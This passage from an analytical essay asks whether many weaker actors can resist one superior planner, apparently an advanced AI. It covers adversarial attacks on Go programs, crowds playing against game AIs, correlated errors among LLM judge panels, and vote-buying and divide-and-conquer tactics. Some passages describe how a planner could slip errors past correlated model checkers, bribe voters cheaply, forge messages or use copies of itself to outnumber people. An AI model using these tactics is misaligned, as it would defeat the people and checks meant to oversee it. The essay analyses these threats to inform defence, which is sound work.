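The targeted attacker's advantage came partly from choosing the right situations in which to remove options. In the smallest game, Kujur also compared it with random removal in exactly the same number of situations, and the targeted attacker still did about 2.2 times as much damage. It learned to pick situations that came up often and in which losing the best option did a lot of harm. Many random removals fall on situations that rarely arise or where another option is nearly as good.

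Targeting matters less when no situation is much more important than the others. In a chase across a small grid, targeted removal did 1.9 times as much damage as random removal. In a contest to collect scattered resources, where many positions were about equally valuable, it did only 1.4 times as much.

A weaker side can also restrain a planner by taking away options, for example by closing a bank account or blocking a network connection. Kujur's results suggest that if it can block only a few options, it should choose them carefully. To do that, it must know something about what the planner needs, but not necessarily the planner's secrets. In the smallest poker game, an attacker that couldn't see the player's private card still did considerably more damage than removing options at random.

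### Three defences that failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring trap by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. After a few months, the adversary hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

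Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, after KataGo had trained for much longer. A retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, reports that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Another adversary found a new trick, which gets KataGo to give up two stones because it expects to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, which is already a superhuman level, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

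The developers added both attacks to KataGo's practice games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which captures larger, longer rings, and it won more than half its games against the May 2024 version.

The second defence was an arms race. The researchers trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary until the copy stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new copy, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final copy could beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to the ninth. An adversary that had taken no part in the arms race, and had less than 5% as much training as the final copy, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

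The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played about as well as top professionals, but attackers could still beat it with rings.

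Here is how each defence did against the best new adversary when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practising known traps (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but the programs seem to have learned to avoid particular rings without learning what the rings have in common. A person would see little difference between these traps and could easily avoid them all.

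The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current version can still be beaten with rings. They think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, or kept learning while an attacker looked for a weakness.

### Robots, StarCraft and Dota 2

The method that beat KataGo grew out of earlier work on simulated robots. Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), trained adversaries against robots that had learned contests such as penalty shoot-outs and wrestling on a round platform. The robots had practised against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries could often win by causing small changes in how a robot moved. But the robots were worse than people at these games, so their weaknesses might have been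 due to a lack of skill. Wang's team attacked KataGo partly to see whether much stronger programs had such weaknesses too.

In two earlier contests, people played against programs that were beating professionals. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won ten straight games of StarCraft II against two professional players, TLO and MaNa. StarCraft is a war game in which both sides build bases and armies in real time. In this case, being unfamiliar helped the stronger side. TLO said afterwards, in a message quoted by Fortune (2019), that AlphaStar was very hard to face because it played nothing like a human and the players had no experience with it.

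MaNa won a live rematch in January 2019 by harassing AlphaStar's base with units carried in by a flying transport. AlphaStar never found a sensible response. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) suspects that two handicaps explain the loss more than any flaw that had been there all along. The live version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the versions that beat MaNa in December could see the whole map at once. It had also received only half as much training as they had.

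The players also had little chance to study any one opponent. AlphaStar was a collection of programs with different strategies, and the two professionals faced a different one in each of their eleven games. A weakness they noticed in one game might not have been there in the next.

OpenAI gave the public a much better chance to find weaknesses. In April 2019, its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The company then let anyone play against the program for about three days. OpenAI said that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program and that it wanted to find out whether they could beat this one too.

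OpenAI's Dota 2 bot won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. Players worked together to list the bot's weaknesses, but OpenAI's Greg Brockman said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

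One team won ten games in a row against OpenAI's bots. If every game had carried the average human chance of winning, about 1 in 170, such a streak would have been practically impossible. ONE Esports reports that the team used a single strategy, split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once instead of fighting as a group. The bots couldn't adjust because OpenAI had switched off their learning for the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that teams therefore repeated whatever had worked best for them.

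But most of the people who beat the program were strong players. GamesBeat counts only 115 winners, 63% of them in the game's top rank. Thousands of ordinary players lost to it.

### What the weaker side needs

Like the Go adversary, the public played a fixed opponent that didn't learn from its losses, but they had far fewer attempts. All the games against people added up to 10.7 years of play. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games a day in training, and at that rate 10.7 years would take less than two hours. An adversary that can practise continuously against a copy of its opponent, and check how the copy would respond to any position, can explore far more possibilities than a crowd can in a weekend.

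The weaker side must also be able to lose many times and keep trying. The Go adversary lost a huge number of practice games, which used up only computing time. A group trying to stop a planner from seizing a power station may get only one attempt, with no chance to learn from failure. It could practise on a copy of the planner if it had one, or perhaps on a similar system. The ring-capturing adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the trick, beat Leela Zero without having trained against it.

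The opponent must also stay the same long enough for the weaker side to use what it has found. In the Go experiments, the side that was still learning usually beat the side that had stopped. KataGo's developers made the first ring trap nearly useless within months, and a planner could do the same by studying its own defeats, since each successful attack shows it what to fix.

Whether that matters depends on how often the weaker side has to win. One blind spot may be enough to stop a planner once, if the weaker side keeps it secret until then. To hold a planner off for years, the weaker side would have to keep finding new weaknesses faster than the planner removes them. That could take a lot of computing. In the nine-round arms race, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to learn to defend against them.

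Results from language models are also discouraging for the weaker side. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs of models, in which attempts to make a model break its safety rules became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. The Go adversary overcame a much larger gap in playing strength, but it had trained at length against the program it had to beat.

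A planner can use the same approach against the weaker side, and people make convenient targets because their habits change slowly. AlphaExploitem already does this on a small scale by searching an opponent's past hands for mistakes. A planner with a good enough model of a person could practise on the model and approach the person only after finding a tactic that works.

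## What numbers add: votes, shared errors and copies

The crowd that played against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots gave the weaker side thousands of separate attempts. A crowd can also pool its members' judgements into one decision, usually by voting. The best-known argument for doing so is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a planner's accounts are honest. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and the voters' errors are independent. If that chance is above 50%, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. Below 50%, the effect reverses:

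| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | If each is right 51% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 98% | under 0.1% |

This happens because the share of correct votes settles near each voter's own chance of being right. Of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, 61 will usually vote correctly, give or take five. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 50 or below, which happens about 2% of the time.

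The last column matters when a planner supplies the evidence. If the planner deceives people well enough that each is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 people almost always gives the wrong answer, and asking one of them at random would be much safer.

### Why separate voters make the same mistakes

Voting in secret stops people from influencing each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead a whole jury, even if the jurors never speak to each other.

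Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each voter is right 65% of the time in those cases. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 15% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 voters is right only 90% of the time instead of 98%. A million voters would do no better, because the majority is nearly always wrong in the misleading cases. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the crowd grows, its chance of error approaches the chance that shared circumstances leave each voter less than 50% likely to be right.

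A planner may be able to choose which cases the crowd judges. If it can make sure the evidence is misleading every time, the crowd's record of being right 90% of the time offers no protection.

Statisticians measure shared error by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. A crowd of *n* voters then has an effective size of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

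The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the actual group's. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voters' errors, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten.

The effective size doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading evidence, the correlation is about 0.09 and the 101 voters count as about ten independent ones. The majority of eleven independent voters of the same ability would be right 75% of the time, but the majority of this crowd is right 90% of the time.

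### Panels of AI models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models make many of the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. People now often use language models to check other models' work, and these shared errors make it less likely that models from different companies will catch what the others miss.

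Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better of two responses to a prompt, using the same 400 pairs each time:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
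| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective size and improved the vote slightly. The three best judges still did better on their own, because the small models made many more mistakes.

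Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

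Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one way of reading the models' judgements, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated. With another way of reading the judgements, the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

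Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 5.2% wrong. That was more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though it was only 17 problems. Voting can't solve these problems, because no model on the panel has the answer. A planner that knew which problems they were could submit wrong answers to them and expect the panel to miss the errors.

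People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six independent judges on the same kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But even with a correlation of 0.2, a human crowd of any size counts as at most five independent forecasters.

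### When one right member is enough

A majority vote can be wrong even when a few members know the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

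A group that can investigate objections doesn't need a majority to catch a fraud. Suppose ten independent checkers each have a 30% chance of noticing one. There is only about a 5% chance that a majority will notice it, but a 97% chance that at least one checker will. The drawback is more false alarms. If each checker also objects to 5% of honest work, about 40% of honest work will draw at least one objection. Extra checkers therefore help most when objections are easy to investigate, such as when a checker can point to the line in the accounts that doesn't add up.

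### Chess champions against crowds

In online chess, crowds have played against single opponents much stronger than most of the crowd's members. In 1996 the champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd that voted on its moves, so when Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people in 1999, the organizers gave the crowd more help.

Four players aged 14 to 19 served as official advisers. After each of Kasparov's moves, they had 12 hours to write recommendations. The crowd then had 18 hours to discuss them on a forum and vote, and the organizers spent 6 hours checking the votes. One adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the forum's ideas into a single tree of moves and replies so people could see what others had already tried. Her recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50.

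Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later wrote that no other game had taken so much effort. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) credits the young advisers, who also used chess programs, with making the game close. It blames the defeat on voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. The crowd did reject Krush's advice at move 51, but later computer analysis shows the position was still a draw. The crowd made the losing move at move 54, when it followed Krush's advice over another adviser's recommendation that would have held the draw.

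In 2024 the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of about 70,000 after 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

A year later, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves. They played Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start to make memorized openings less useful. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the crowd played the move with the most votes. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd had five coaches, wrote more than 30,000 forum comments and cast 508,000 votes. That is about 16,000 votes per move, so only about one player in nine voted on a typical move.

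The crowd nearly lost the game on move five. About 35% of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. Each of those voters, playing Carlsen alone, would have been in serious trouble almost at once. One of the coaches, Dane Mattson, told TarjeiJS that the discussion later became more organized. Players looked for tempting moves that could lose the game, warned each other about them, and prepared answers to Carlsen's likely replies. Carlsen said that after the opening they "didn't give me a single chance".

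These crowds were organized. They played one side of a single game and chose each move by vote. Discussion made their opinions less independent, but it also spread good ideas. Unlike Condorcet's voters, who never learn from each other, a player who would never have found a strong move could follow the analysis on the forum and see why it worked.

The games don't show how much the numbers added. Nobody had the five coaches play Carlsen without the crowd, and they might have drawn too. Carlsen's advantage over the coaches was also small compared with a modern chess program's advantage over Carlsen, which is closer to the advantage a planner might have. A planner could also read a public forum and steer the game towards positions that the crowd had misjudged.

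### Why large crowds are easy to forecast

A planner that can't predict a single coin toss can still forecast the share of heads in a thousand tosses, and its forecast becomes more accurate as the number of tosses grows. If a million people each toss a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, so it will fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95 times in 100.

The planner can also change the result with very little influence over each person. Suppose a million people vote in an election and each one is equally likely to choose either side. If the planner raises everyone's chance of voting for its candidate from 50% to 50.1%, the candidate wins about 98% of the time. The jury theorem favours the planner here, because a large vote magnifies any small bias that all the voters share.

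The planner may not need half of them. Suppose it sends a malicious file to a million people, and each has an independent 2% chance of opening it. It can expect about 20,000 people to open the file, and the number will usually be within 300 of that. If it needs only one person to open the file, each extra recipient makes the attack more likely to succeed.

Correlation makes totals harder to predict. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share as

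*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of people and *p* is each person's chance of, say, voting yes. For a million people at 50%, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 0.05 to 5 percentage points. But this helps the weaker side only if the planner doesn't know what is causing the correlation. If people are all reacting to the same news report, a planner that saw the report first, or wrote it, can forecast the total accurately again.

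### Whether the weaker side has more members

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that people would not necessarily outnumber an AI planner. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains a system can then use the same computers to run many copies.

Karnofsky's example is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person could do from a computer, arriving around 2036. Training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run some 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers,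 there could soon be billions of them.

These numbers are rough assumptions, and the argument also assumes that the copies would work together against people. Cold Takes says little about how they would, beyond suggesting that they could email each other. But AI agents can already work together in large numbers when people direct them to. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running on the same internal model, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

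OpenAI took steps to stop the agents from all making the same mistake. It told some groups to try to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to try to prove that it can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different methods, then collected their most useful ideas and passed them on, including to the group that later found the solution. A computer could check the proof, so the agents didn't have to vote on whether it was right.

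Copies are better at dividing up work than at checking each other. If one copy has a blind spot, the others probably have it too, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The weaker side could use this against the planner, much as Kellin Pelrine beat the same Go program again and again. But OpenAI's agents shared what they learned much faster than the people who played Carlsen. Those people posted about 30,000 comments in six and a half weeks, while the agents sent 2.7 million messages in less than four days.

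## How one planner defeats many who cannot coordinate

The crowds that played chess against Kasparov and Carlsen wanted their own side to win, and the jury theorem likewise assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is right. But a planner may be able to pay people to vote against their own interests. Paying off a large group whose members can't rely on each other may cost less than paying off a single person, even if every member understands what the planner is doing.

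### Paying extra for decisive votes

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó worked out how to do it. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, uses a committee of three, but the method works for any number. Suppose 101 people vote on a motion that will cost each of them $10 if it passes, and passing takes 51 votes. The planner wants it to pass. It promises each voter $11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, meaning that the motion would have failed without it, and a penny for any other yes vote. Each voter then faces these results:

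| Yes votes among the other 100 | If I vote no | If I vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | $0 | +$0.01 |
| Exactly 50 | $0 | +$1 |
| 51 or more | −$10 | −$9.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all 101 people vote yes. No single vote changes the result. The planner pays each voter a penny, $1.01 in total, for a result that costs the voters $1,010. If one person who stood to lose $10 had made the decision alone, the planner would have had to pay that person more than $10.

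The planner never pays the $11, but the voters have to believe that it would. If exactly 51 people had voted yes, each of those votes would have been decisive and the planner would have owed $561. For the scheme to cost only $1.01, the planner therefore has to look able to pay $561. It can halve the cost by making the offer to only 52 voters, because no single vote is decisive when 52 people vote yes.

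The voters can't solve this problem by talking. They can all promise each other to vote no, but each still does better by voting yes, whether or not the others keep their word.

The result depends on strong assumptions. There is only one briber, it can see how everyone voted, and the voters care only about money and the outcome. Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may help explain why some American interest groups receive benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend on politics. That ratio is weak evidence of cheap capture, though, since politicians may have had other reasons to grant the benefits.

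### The "P + epsilon" attack

A similar trick works on voters who have no stake in the decision. Programs that run on a cryptocurrency network can't observe the outside world, so designers have proposed asking the network's users to vote on facts, such as the price of a currency. One such proposal, SchellingCoin, would reward everyone who votes with the majority, so users who expect the others to tell the truth would earn the reward by telling the truth too.

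Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, describes an attack on this system that the computer scientist Andrew Miller devised. In Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, the reward is *P* and the attacker promises slightly more than *P* to anyone who votes for a particular falsehood, but only if the falsehood loses. With a reward of $1 and a promise of $1.01, a voter can expect:

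| | Vote for the truth | Vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | $1 | $1.01 |
| Most others vote for the falsehood | $0 | $1 |

Voting for the falsehood pays better in both rows, so the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to join it, because the attacker bears the risk of failure. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can be on the losing side, so the attacker needs about $505 in reserve.

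Randomizing does not protect the voters from the attack because, unlike in matching pennies, one option always pays more. If each voted for the truth with a probability slightly above one half, the truth would probably win and nearly half of them would collect the bribe. But any one voter could earn more by choosing the falsehood every time, so the voters would not keep to this arrangement.

Another repair is to let the voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the round before. This is meant to force an attacker to corrupt every later round too. Buterin points out that it fails if voters expect the attacker to win one distant round by bribery, because the voters just before that round then have a reason to cooperate with the attacker, and so do the voters before them, back to the present.

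A better defense is to have voters put down a large deposit, which they lose if they end up in the minority on a close vote. If the deposit is $100, the attacker has to promise each voter more than $100, and the reserve it needs rises from about $505 to more than $50,000. It still gets that money back if the attack succeeds, so deposits stop only attackers who cannot raise that much. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, concludes that a large enough attacker can still exploit many systems of this kind.

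In theory, the attack also works on Bitcoin, whose operators earn a reward only if they back the version of the record that the majority ends up backing. But Bitcoin had survived up to the time Buterin was writing. One possible reason is that enough operators would refuse the bribe on principle to make an attacker doubt it would work.

### Contracts that keep out a rival

Customers can be just as vulnerable without voting on anything. An exclusive contract is a promise to buy from only one seller. From the 1950s, some lawyers and economists argued that a monopolist could not profit from using such contracts just to keep rivals out, because customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains. If each of 100 customers loses $14 and the monopolist gains only $10 from each, it can't afford to compensate them for signing.

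Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley argued in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that a monopolist may not need to compensate customers fully for signing exclusive contracts. Suppose a rival has to win at least 15 of the 100 customers to compete. Once 86 have signed, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. Paying 86 customers $14 each would cost $1,204, more than the $1,000 the monopolist would gain. But a customer who expects all the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so that customer loses nothing by signing and will do it for a token payment.

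Unlike Dal Bó's voters, these customers can hold out if they trust each other, because refusing is best for each customer who expects the others to refuse. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later showed that a seller may be able to prevent this by making different offers to different customers.

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, tested a version with one seller and two buyers, in which the rival needs both buyers. If both refuse to sign, each earns 500 points. If either signs, each earns 165, plus whatever the seller pays them for signing. Keeping the rival out is worth 450 points to the seller. A payment of 336 makes signing worthwhile whatever the other buyer does, and the seller can afford to pay that to one buyer but not both.

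In theory, a seller that approaches the buyers one at a time doesn't even have to pay the 336. The first buyer can work out that if it refuses, the seller will pay the second buyer to sign instead. Since the rival will stay out either way, the first buyer should sign for a single point, and the seller then doesn't need the second buyer.

Boone and colleagues had 198 students play 20 rounds, with new partners each round. The payoffs reflected what a rival would have done, but no actual rival took part.

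| How the seller made its offers | Exclusion rate | Average cost of exclusion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both buyers at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers to both buyers at once | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

Approaching the buyers one at a time made exclusion much more common, as the theory predicts. Making them different offers at the same time did not clearly increase it. The theory was wrong about the price, because first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less. People in other bargaining experiments also turn down offers they find insulting, even when refusing costs them money. The sellers adapted and offered the first buyer about 180 points on average. If that buyer signed, they offered the second almost nothing.

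So the buyers' pride protected them somewhat, but it mostly raised the price of exclusion without preventing it. It would probably protect them less against a planner that had worked out the lowest offer each buyer would accept.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, ran a similar experiment in which some buyers could send each other messages before deciding. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, messages made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. When the seller could make each buyer a different offer, it responded to messages by paying one buyer well and the other badly. With messages allowed, exclusion was therefore more likely when the seller could treat the buyers differently. According to Boone and colleagues, this ability made no such difference when the buyers couldn't communicate.

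In a follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), Landeo and Spier found that messages between the buyers and the would-be rival also helped the buyers hold out together.

### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

A ruler can use the same method with force instead of contracts. In the 1990s the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler who takes wealth from one group and gives some of it to another. The ruler fails only if both groups resist, and each group loses something by resisting. The group that gets a share has no selfish reason to resist, and the victims don't resist because they would fail alone.

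Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned this model into an experiment with groups of three people, one ruler and two citizens. The ruler could attack a citizen, which destroyed 3 of that citizen's points and gave the ruler another 3. The ruler could attack both citizens, or attack one and give the other citizen one of the points taken.

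Weingast's solution relies on the citizens facing the ruler repeatedly. Each citizen resists any attack on the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever fails to resist, they stop helping each other and the ruler robs both from then on. A citizen who accepts the one-point bribe therefore gives up protection against losing six points in every later round. With the payoffs in the experiment, this deters the ruler if citizens value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

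But the ruler can also remember who resisted, and if the ruler always responds by attacking a favoured citizen who resists, that citizen has a strong reason to keep quiet. Cason and Mui found that many rulers did this. In one set of eight-round games, they looked at those in which the ruler attacked in nearly every round. In nine of these games, only the favoured citizen resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the ruler then switched to attacking that citizen.

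Rulers also learned not to attack both citizens at once. When they tried it in the first ten rounds, the citizens defeated them 69% of the time. After that, more than 95% of attacks targeted only one citizen.

In some sessions, the citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. They couldn't bind themselves, and the ruler didn't see the messages. This table gives the share of later rounds in which the ruler divided the citizens by attacking one of them:

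| | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same partners for the whole session | 67.4% | under 45% |

Talking and repeated play each helped, and helped most together. Repeated play was less effective in shorter games. When games lasted eight rounds on average but could end at any time, rulers still attacked 87.9% of the time if there were no messages, not significantly less often than when they had new partners every round.

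The favoured citizen's message mattered most. The two citizens resisted together at most 4% of the time when that citizen didn't announce an intention to resist, but between 48% and 70% of the time when both announced it. A purely selfish citizen would never have given up the bribe in a single round, so these results depend on some people being willing to give it up to stop a wrong done to someone else.

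People seem to coordinate resistance better when they can talk freely than when they can only answer yes or no. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, report that successful joint resistance rose from 15% with restricted messages to 58% when participants could write whatever they liked. The experiment used small groups with a few dollars at stake. Outside the lab, two groups may distrust each other more, and the penalty for failed resistance may be prison or death.

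### Raising the price

The most direct way to stop decisive-vote bribes is to hide the votes. A planner that sees only whether the motion passed has to offer at least 51 of the 101 voters more than $10 each, payable if it does. Dal Bó shows that the price is about the same if the planner can see the votes but can only make simple offers, which pay a fixed sum for a yes vote whatever the others do. Here are the lowest prices for the example under different arrangements:

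| Arrangement | Least the planner has to pay |
|---|---|
| Open vote, majority decides | about $0.52 |
| The same, but voting yes costs each voter $2 in guilt | about $105 |
| Secret vote, majority decides | just over $510 |
| Open vote, everyone must agree | just over $1,010 |

The second row shows that guilt about one's own vote raises the price of buying it, because the planner has to compensate each person it buys. Losses that depend on the outcome don't raise the price, since no voter can change the outcome alone. A legislator's fear of angering constituents has the same effect as guilt, but only if they can see how the legislator voted. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret votes unless the people voting answer to well-informed constituents.

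Even with a secret ballot, the planner can still buy the result for about half of what the voters lose. In a large election it can also see the vote totals, and Dal Bó mentions complicated schemes based on the totals that would cost almost nothing. To use them, however, the planner would have to advertise its bribes to the whole electorate, and the schemes can fail if people choose their votes at random.

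Requiring unanimity makes every yes vote decisive, so the planner has to compensate everyone in full. This protects a group that mainly needs to stop the planner from getting something approved. But unanimity is dangerous if the group may need to act against the planner, because the planner can block any action by bribing one member.

Dal Bó also considers a committee that can hold a secret vote on switching to unanimity before it votes on the motion. The planner can then no longer capture the committee for free, but the price depends on how many members must agree to switch. If all 101 must agree, the planner can block the switch by paying one member just over $10. If any one member can force the switch, the planner has to pay the full $1,010, but every member can then veto any proposal, including good ones.

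Adding members may make a group easier to control. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) found that the cheapest way for a planner to guarantee that a proposal passes is to openly offer small bribes to a large majority, since each member then expects it to pass anyway. In their model, larger committees are cheaper to capture, and so are committees that vote openly or one member at a time. Committees are more expensive to capture when they require a larger majority or have more diverse members.

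Voters can defeat the bribes with a binding agreement, but not with promises alone. If the 101 voters sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes owes the others $20, the planner has to add at least $20 to each offer. The voters need enough money to pay the fines and someone to collect them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose by making deals among legislators enforceable. But a party leader who can make everyone vote no can usually get them to vote yes too, and the planner may find it easier to bribe the leader.

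### How the planner can use the group's own tools

The remedies can conflict. A contract that fines people for voting yes requires members to see each other's votes, which a secret ballot prevents. Secrecy also fails if the planner has a spy who can read the ballots. The planner can then pay for decisive votes just as before, while the public can no longer hold anyone responsible. Dal Bó concludes that the group would do better to vote openly in that case.

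Messages help people resist, but a planner who reads them can learn whom to attack. In an experiment, Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that letting citizens talk raised the share of rounds with no attack from 7% to between 25% and 37%. When rulers could read the messages, citizens changed what they wrote, and rulers used the messages to choose their victims.

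Hiding who resisted has the opposite effect. In the 2012 study, Cason and Mui shuffled the citizens' labels after every round in some sessions, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted before. Favoured citizens then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, even though the citizens couldn't talk. Real rulers try to prevent such anonymity. Cason and Mui cite China's government, which had recently required microblog users to register under their real names.

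A planner that can forge messages may not need to punish anyone. In the experiment, citizens hardly ever resisted together unless the favoured one had announced an intention to resist. Replacing that one message with a refusal would probably have stopped them. Once people suspect forgery, they may also stop believing genuine messages. They can protect themselves by using codes or meeting in person, but both take preparation, and the planner can still block the messages or ban the meeting.

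A public signal avoids some of these problems. If a thousand people each get a private letter with a call to resist, none knows who else got one, but if they all hear the same siren, each knows that the others heard it too. Weingast saw a constitution as such a signal, agreed in advance. It sets out which acts every group should resist, so the groups don't have to negotiate while the ruler is attacking one of them, and the ruler has fewer messages to intercept.

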